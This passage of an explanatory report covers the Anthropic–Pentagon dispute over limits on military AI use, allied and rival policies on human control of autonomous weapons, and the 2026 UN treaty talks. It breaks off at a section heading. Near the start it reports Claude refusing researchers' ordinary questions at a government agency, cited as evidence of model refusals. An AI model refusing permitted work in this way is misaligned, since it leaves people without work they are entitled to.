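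The majority's evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's worry that a model might refuse an order in combat was reasonable, which did not require many past cases. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

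The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

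*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven. Anthropic has kept both limits. It told investors in the prospectus for its November share sale that they had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

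### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked note to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might like one military operation and dislike another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. This is close to the Pentagon's position. Amodei had also disclaimed any say over particular operations, but he defended a limit on kinds of use.

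It is less clear whether Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of a close relationship between the armed forces and all four companies, which the Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Hegseth claimed that other suppliers had never objected, and he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Both suggest that Google and xAI accepted the terms, but the order doesn't prove what each signed contract contains.

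### The rule for all suppliers

On 5 June the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered a new Directive 3000.09. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

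Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can end a contract "for default" if the supplier is at fault, or "for convenience" without any fault. An agency that needs the company can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example for testing or urgent operations, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

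The memorandum never mentions usage policies, and section 2(c) covers what a supplier is able to do. Read strictly, a contractual promise that the supplier can't enforce, like Anthropic's, might not violate that section. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, reads the memorandum as aimed at any AI company that wants to limit government use, which is probably what the White House meant. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is a harder case for suppliers, since the training can prevent a use even if nobody at the company intervenes.

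Section 2(d) forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this doesn't address Amodei's complaint that too much surveillance is lawful. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era framework that prohibited certain uses outright, and that it offers no framework of its own.

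### Who should decide

The argument for the government's side is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the armed forces something they depend on and then reserving control over lawful uses of it. A company that can block autonomous weapons could, by the same right, block a missile defence that most citizens want.

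Hegseth himself weakened this argument by saying he had many other suppliers. A company's refusal amounts to a veto only if every other capable company also refuses, or if its product is so much better that the armed forces can't do without it. Voters also can't punish decisions they don't know about, and the Pentagon does not publish which autonomous weapons it has approved.

The argument for letting the maker set limits is that it knows the product's weaknesses. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's operations. A company can decline to certify its product for a use without trying to control how the customer operates.

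The Pentagon can reply that it tests models too, and that a buyer who knows the risks may accept them, but civilians near the target bear many of those risks. A better objection is that Anthropic's argument, like the campaigners' argument from inaccuracy, will no longer apply once the technology improves. Anthropic would then have to rely on its values, which it also invoked, and Hegseth objected to an unelected executive's values in particular. A group of Catholic theologians supports the company on moral grounds that don't depend on accuracy, arguing that autonomous weapons shift responsibility from people to machines (Payne, *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support ‘Clear Boundaries’*).

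One company's refusal may also achieve little, because another company may reach an agreement instead, as OpenAI did within hours. A refusal can still make a dispute public, as this one did.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. They disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, such as driving away the company's other customers or forcing it to sell to the military.

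### What the polls asked

Pollsters asked about these powers separately. Morning Consult's poll for ITIF took place on 25 February, between Hegseth's ultimatum and his deadline, so respondents judged a penalty that had been threatened but not imposed. The YouGov poll for *The Economist* followed on 6–9 March. Data for Progress questioned 1,251 likely voters online on 6–8 March for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against government surveillance. Demand Progress published the results as *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). The table paraphrases all the questions because the published summaries do not quote them.

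| Poll | Question | Company's side | Government's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | May companies restrict use of their AI, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access to ensure national security? | 53% | 29% |
| ITIF | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% | 29% |
| ITIF | Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 45% no | 35% yes |
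| YouGov | May companies restrict military use of their tools, or may the military use them any way it wants? | 44% | 25% |
| Demand Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no | Not published |
| Demand Progress | Should it be able to compel unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data? | 66% no | Not published |

More respondents sided with the companies than against them on every question, but some of the wording favored the companies. The Pentagon had demanded lawful uses, whereas "any way it wants" and "unrestricted" suggest no limits. ITIF's phrase about ensuring national security favored the Pentagon, and the companies still led by 24 points. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who had heard of it, 50% called the penalty overreach and 35% called it necessary, a slightly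 narrower gap than among all adults.

Republicans split from Democrats more sharply in March. In ITIF's February poll, 43% of Republicans thought that companies should be free to set limits. In YouGov's March poll, 24% of Republicans sided with the companies and 47% with the military, while Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%. Between the two polls, Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". His attack probably had some effect, but the polls can't be used to measure it because their questions differed.

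People's views on company limits can differ from their views on AI targeting, because the first question is about who should set the rules. In ITIF's poll, nearly twice as many Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force as would let companies impose limits. Someone who supports AI target selection can still think it wrong to force a company to take part, and an opponent may want Congress to ban it but resent a chief executive for trying. Anthropic did not oppose AI targeting in general and objected only to the step where no person decides.

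Some of the support for letting companies restrict military use may reflect concern about surveillance rather than weapons. ITIF asked about surveillance and autonomous weapons in a single question. When Demand Progress asked about military operations and citizens' data separately, opposition to compelling companies was 13 points higher for the data. The support also doesn't seem to come from trust in the companies. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

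## Human control in the policies of other governments

Like the Pentagon, other governments promise that people will stay in control of weapons, and most keep similar flexibility about what that means. An officer who approves a strike on a rocket truck clearly meets their standards, whether an analyst or a program found the truck. None of the standards described here requires a person to approve each attack, and they also seem to allow a drone that hunts trucks while a person watches and can call it off. It is less clear whether they allow a drone that has no radio link and nobody watching it.

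### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry says this could mean real-time supervision, or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

Under that second option, an officer who tells a drone what kind of truck to look for, in which area and for how long has set its operational parameters. The policy could therefore allow the drone with no radio link if the ministry, which decides case by case, judged that such limits were enough human involvement for that mission. The ministry also argues that constant supervision can be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint", and gives the example of a ship that must fire at hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react.

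Britain also says it has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. It told the UN in 2024 that the term means weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The commitment is close to circular, because it rules out only weapons that British policy already forbids. Britain can make this commitment even though Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx gun, which is an autonomous weapon by the American definition.

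An older British definition had a similar effect. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a parliamentary inquiry that the definition described a system able to understand "higher-level intent", which would seem to cover only highly sophisticated future AI. The pledge not to build such weapons therefore ruled out little.

The UK Ministry of Defence published more detailed rules in November 2024. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, bases policy on "meaningful human control" exercised through human involvement appropriate to the context. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, the group behind that phrase, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, which had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons. But JSP 936 doesn't require the control over individual attacks that Article 36 had demanded.

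The document imposes some useful duties, using "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Project teams must state where people are involved and who is responsible in every agreed use of a system. They must define the conditions the system is built for and limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must withdraw it until somebody reviews it.

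JSP 936 also covers decision-support software, which the American Directive leaves out. It requires a label on anything that AI helped to produce. But where software advises an operator, it only recommends identifying other sources of information and where they came from. This is the safeguard an officer most needs when the screen shows only a label and a score. The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. That falls short of Article 36's demand that operators know why a particular object is on the target list.

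In Britain, a military AI project's ethical risk rating determines who approves it. The highest risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers, while teams can settle minor ones much lower down. AI that applies force gets "special attention", but it reaches the top only if its rating is high enough, and projects are rated on the assumption that their planned safeguards will work. A weapon may therefore not reach senior officials if its team trusts those safeguards, whereas in the United States a similar autonomous weapon would go to them because of its type, unless an exemption applies.

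Even the rules that say "must" are less strict than the word suggests. The cover note calls the rules in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Has Britain dropped the rule?

The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported on 30 May 2026 that UK ministers were re-examining the constraint that "lethal weapons systems should always require humans to choose the targets", and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care.

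The 2022 policy contains no such requirement. Its operative sentence, quoted in the Financial Times, is about weapons that select targets themselves. Carns insisted that his views fitted current policy, and the text supports him. He pointed out that Britain already had missiles that could fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the paper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could heavily strain the law of responsibility and civilian protection.

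The officials' proposal goes further than Carns did. Taking the human out of the loop can be consistent with the policy if somebody has set the weapon's limits beforehand, but making human involvement optional would conflict with the word "must" in the policy. The Financial Times treats the two ideas as one debate, which makes the existing rule look stricter than it is and obscures the part of the proposal that would change it.

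Britain has not announced that change. The government began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer. After the UN conference in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

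Britain's spending on military AI is moving faster than its policy wording. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts the British budget for autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data.

The UK's main targeting project still depends on people's approval. The £1 billion Digital Targeting Web is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons. A prototype of the army's part of it, Asgard, used "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools", according to a reporter quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. In an example from POST, Parliament's research office, a ship shoots down some of the drones approaching an island base and passes data on the rest to a headquarters,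 where human "deciders" confirm the threat. According to a study described in UK Defence Journal, measuring success by targets per hour "risks excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that win wars.

### Allies with looser or narrower wording

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The Cove quotes the principle closest to targeting, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and says that "clear human responsibility shall apply". It doesn't specify when a person must make a decision. The principle on governability is more demanding. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that starts behaving in unintended ways, which nobody can do to a drone they can't contact. A drone that switches itself off after an hour solves this only if the fault lasts longer than the hour.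 The principles are political commitments, so each member's own rules still govern its forces.

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones. In 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In 2021 the French defence ethics committee rejected weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the framework set for them and that act without any assessment of the situation by military command. It accepted "partially autonomous" lethal weapons, which commanders may allow to identify and even engage targets within limits of time and space. A drone that a French officer sent for an hour to an area the officer had studied might well fall into the accepted category.

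Germany's best-known statement is in the 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely removed from human control. The word "completely" makes it unclear whether this includes drones with preset limits. The agreement was between political parties and doesn't bind soldiers, and that coalition has since left office. France and Germany both backed treaty negotiations at the UN in 2025, while Britain stayed out, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

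Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 calls for lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls. According to an article in The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet tell commanders how to apply these to a target that AI has recommended. The article adds that, in practice, Australian commanders working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, although they answer to Australian law. NATO countries adopted the American Maven Smart System in 2025, according to *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* in the Russian magazine Эксперт.

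### China, Russia and the voluntary declaration

China says that it wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would touch very little. Its 2018 working paper for the UN talks listed five basic characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it starts;
- it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
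- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban clearly doesn't cover the drone that hunts rocket trucks, because it looks for one kind of target and learns nothing on the way. A weapon with the fourth characteristic is already illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. A state could accept this ban and still field drones that find and kill particular kinds of people without anybody's approval.

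In 2022 China added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that people can suspend at any time. A drone without a radio link doesn't meet that test, but it isn't clearly banned either. China's papers set out a negotiating position, not orders to its commanders.

Russia accepts the need for human control but says each state should choose what form it takes. In papers for the UN talks in the early 2020s, it named several forms, including limits on targets, limits on time and area, and the ability to intervene. Under this approach, a state can choose a form that its weapon already satisfies.

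Israel, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine have endorsed the voluntary, American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. It calls for personnel to take appropriate care, for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and for armed forces to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The last provision resembles NATO's and, read strictly, would exclude drones with no communications link. But the United States evidently doesn't read it strictly, since it wrote the declaration while keeping a Directive that permits such drones.

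In 2024, India published a framework for judging whether AI is trustworthy enough for its armed forces. Its five headings are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human control has no separate heading, but a test of reliability would be relevant to any weapon that acts on its own.

| Government or alliance | Standard | Legal force | Must a person approve each attack? | Drone with no radio link | Date |
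|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement", meant to achieve "meaningful human control" | Internal ministry policy | No | Possible, if preset limits count as enough involvement | 2022; detailed rules 2024 |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; ability to deactivate systems | Political commitment | No | Doubtful on a strict reading | 2021, revised 2024 |
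| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; partial autonomy within limits | Ministerial statement and advisory opinion | No | Possible, within limits of time and space | 2019 and 2021 |
| Germany | No lethal weapons completely removed from human control | Coalition agreement of a former government | No | Unclear | 2021 |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Departmental policy | No operational standard yet | No operational standard yet | 2026 |
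| China | Would ban only weapons with five listed characteristics | Negotiating position | No | Not banned, but not clearly "acceptable" | 2018 and 2022 |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Negotiating position | No | Possible | Early 2020s |
| Israel, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine | Appropriate care, senior oversight, ability to deactivate | Voluntary declaration | No | Doubtful on a strict reading | 2023 |
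| India | Five tests of trustworthy AI | Evaluation framework for the armed forces | Not among the five headings | Not among the five headings | 2024 |

### What jamming changes

Governments under attack have a practical reason to want more autonomy in their weapons than these documents suggest. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

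Most remedies for jamming keep a person in charge. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It also uses mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. Ukraine has put more effort into onboard AI. Usually, an operator picks the target and software keeps the drone locked on to it for the final seconds after the signal fails, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy.

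Last-mile autonomy is also cheap. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a target-lock module from $150. The firm says it raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. Even the least favourable of those figures would cut the cost per hit by 40%. So an army can get much of the benefit without letting software choose the target.

A fully autonomous drone that never transmits also doesn't reveal its operator's location, and it needs less of the operator's time. As Эксперт points out, the more drones one operator handles, the more often the operator must leave decisions to the onboard software. An army short of trained crews will be under pressure to do so even where nobody is jamming its drones.

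Carns argued from the enemy's example. A senior British military official made the same point in a December 2025 lecture, saying that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine".

But a country defending itself also has more to lose from mistakes, because its weapons fly over its own towns and its neighbours'. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Under that theory, jamming may have confused the drones even though their autonomy was meant to overcome it.

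### Stated policy and the weapons in use

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas to reach an operator. Without an antenna, nobody could have approved the final choice of target. The wreckage also contained an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, which let specialists see what the software had learned to attack.

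The operators' role in choosing the target is less clear. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was to find a target by itself, probably propane tanks. Hindustan Times also reports that they launched it towards a petrol station, but adds that they designated no target. Ruberry (2026) simply labels the drone "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. If the station was the target, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the station was just a place to search, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

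Either version is consistent with Russia's position, since operators chose the place and the class of object. Britain's position would at least require asking whether that was enough human involvement near an apartment building. People apparently died because the drone failed to get round a building on its way in, not because it recognised the wrong target. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building.

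Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human makes the decision to use the technology. In that month's tests of last-mile autonomy, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. But "the decision to use the technology" is broader than a decision to strike a particular truck, because it also covers launching a drone that nobody then watches. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine also uses the Saker Scout, a drone that looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of equipment and can strike what it finds. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover any such drone that attacked soldiers without an operator's approval.

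Israel's assurances mostly concern software that proposes targets and do not cover the Harpy, a munition that hunts radar transmitters. The Harpy is more autonomous than a program that lists people as targets, but it raises fewer worries because it attacks objects that are military by nature.

South Korean officials said that a soldier made the decision to fire the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made for the border with North Korea, but the gun reportedly had a mode in which it could fire by itself. The disputed use of Turkey's Kargu-2 drone in Libya also raises doubt about whether a person made the decision to fire.

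In January 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, with software that lets the drones plan their own routes when jammed. It is unclear from the broadcast how such a swarm would attack. If the soldier had to approve every strike and took ten seconds over each, 200 approvals would take about 33 minutes.

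## The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons

Whether governments turn their promises of human control into binding rules depends mainly on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. Many states and campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any deal was therefore likely to be limited to terms every party would accept. One state can also obstruct the meetings. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for that year's annual meeting unless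 observers faced restrictions, so the other parties had to meet informally.

The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days in that time. During its second session in 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" of possible elements, which delegates revised until September 2026.

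### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Supporters disagree about which weapons to ban. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. For the others, it would limit targets and the time and place of use, and require human supervision.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC explains why it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A drone that recognises soldiers would also have to recognise when one is wounded or trying to surrender, because attacking that soldier is illegal. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would get hold of the weapons and that police forces would adopt them, although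 human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. The ban would apply only to weapons that look for people, so it would not cover a drone that looks for rocket trucks, even though the strike would probably kill the crew.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) calls for a ban on weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, and for regulation of all other autonomous weapons. If the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions, it adds little, because the law already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Many of its supporters presumably read it more broadly, as a ban on weapons without human control.

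| Weapon | ICRC | Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Ban | Ban if it has no human control or oversight and nobody can use it lawfully |
| Weapon whose effects its users cannot foresee | Ban | Probably a ban, unless people oversee it closely |
| Drone that hunts rocket trucks for an hour with no radio link | Regulate, with limits that would probably stop this mission | Depends on whether limits set before launch count as control |
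| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew watches | Regulate | Regulate |

### The American case for guidance

The United States argues that existing law covers these weapons and that states need guidance on applying it, which need not be binding. In a submission to the Secretary-General, it said its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems like the Phalanx gun and the Aegis ship-defence system, "which have been employed for decades without controversy". If the law of war has been adequate for those systems, the category as a whole doesn't obviously need new law.

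American diplomats expanded on the proposal in September 2026, when the parties met to prepare for November's review conference. They wanted more detailed work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges about what each state does in practice, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in early October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

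States can revise guidance as the technology changes, and the countries that own most of the weapons might accept it. Guidance also suits a subject on which states have little shared practice to write down. But the Phalanx's record at sea shows little about a drone searching farmland. Austria's delegate warned in September that without common legal rules each country would develop its own interpretation. This has largely happened already, since Britain, France, China and Russia all endorse human control in terms that leave room for weapons they have or may want.

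A binding treaty would not automatically end the differences between countries. When delegates debated measures of control in the final week of the expert talks, the ICRC defended the draft partly by pointing out that it set no maximum area or operating time for a weapon. Under such a treaty, one army could send out a truck-hunting drone for an hour and another for a day, and both could claim to comply. Binding force would matter much more for an outright ban, which leaves less to interpretation.

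### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, after the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for running past a deadline without formally missing it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its elements include the working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system and confirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. They require control and human judgement to ensure that users comply with that law. They also contain measures to reduce risks, including bias in the software, and state that people cannot pass responsibility to a machine.

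Delegates argued hardest over the role of humans. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final week of talks, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and the report used the new word order.

The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why governments cared about this small change in wording. Israel had objected that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. It wanted to count design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways of exercising judgement. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. Britain answered that human control is only one of several kinds of control that help armed forces obey the law. Greece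 preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The text allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. Singapore worried instead that a proposal for people to be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation would require too much control. Its delegate called this impossible for air defence, where a threat can arrive within seconds, and thought it contradicted the idea of autonomy.

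Even the ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. However, the ICRC insisted that all the measures in the draft were a minimum, while Canada thought states should choose among them according to context.

An officer who limits the truck-hunting drone to one area for one hour has probably exercised indirect control as the adopted text uses the term. The elements seem to allow that drone even without a radio link, if the officer can foresee its effects well enough to judge that the attack is lawful. They don't cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, because it doesn't fit the description of a weapon system.

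The experts reached consensus largely by cutting. The table compares the adopted elements with two earlier drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four specific measures | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect, with some basic measures |
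| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban | Ban on use | No specific ban |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Included | Included | Left out |
| Kinds of target | Only those military by nature | No such limit | No such limit |

Delegates also dropped references to ethics, a requirement for a new legal review after a system has changed, and a rule that a person must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Where later drafts in the table became less demanding, the change was deliberate. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said the group had run out of time on several of the dropped subjects, including reviews of modified systems.

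France praised the adopted text for its clear prohibitions, while Cuba regretted that delegates had removed prohibitions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the text still prohibits things that existing law already forbids. The ICRC concluded that the text restates general rules but does not turn them into the specific guidance that people developing and using the weapons need.

Some governments wanted to ensure that even this text created no obligations. Before the adoption, Turkey said that "must" in the elements refers only to duties a state already has, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, so on its reading the same sentence could refer to more duties for its neighbours than for Turkey. It also said that the text doesn't require constant direct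 human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### From 42 states to 163

A year before the adoption, 42 states declared the rolling text good enough to start negotiations. In their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), they welcomed "growing convergence" on context-appropriate human judgement and control. They were convinced that delegates could settle the remaining differences before the mandate ended, and wanted to leave any unresolved ones to the negotiations.

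The 42 states were partly right. The differences did shrink enough for consensus, but mostly because delegates removed the disputed passages, including some that the 42 had counted on. The September 2026 text is weaker than the one they had called sufficient. Supporters still called it sufficient because they mainly wanted negotiations to start. Brazil listed the missing safeguards but called the elements a firm foundation, and Norway argued that negotiators could restore what had been removed.

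By August, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to negotiate, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the CCW's parties. In early September, Brazil spoke in favour of negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so on behalf of the African parties.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. According to Excélsior, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

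Such a resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, and a state can vote for talks without wanting a binding result. Governments' positions in the autumn of 2026 varied more than the vote suggests.

| States | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposed; prefers guidance on existing law and a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Opposed; sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its form of control |
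| Israel | Opposed; willing to continue discussions in the CCW |
| Turkey | Opposed; the talks should not serve as a step towards one |
| China | In favour in principle, once conditions are ripe |
| India | Wants more time for deliberation and exchanges on national practice; warns against stigmatising the technology |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate with broad support; didn't say in September whether the result should bind |
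| Japan, South Korea | Want rules or talks that keep the major powers involved |
| Singapore | Shares the goal, but considers a premature treaty ineffective |
| France, Germany | Ready to work on an instrument; France suggested negotiations but would accept a weaker mandate |
| Switzerland, Norway | Want negotiations towards binding rules, possibly with non-binding guidelines alongside |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed immediate negotiations on a binding instrument |
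| Colombia, Cuba, Philippines, South Africa | Want a mandate to negotiate |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it calculated ambiguity. China can support a treaty in speeches and decide for itself when conditions are ripe for one, and a treaty that used its narrow definition of autonomous weapons would require it to give up little.

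### The review conference

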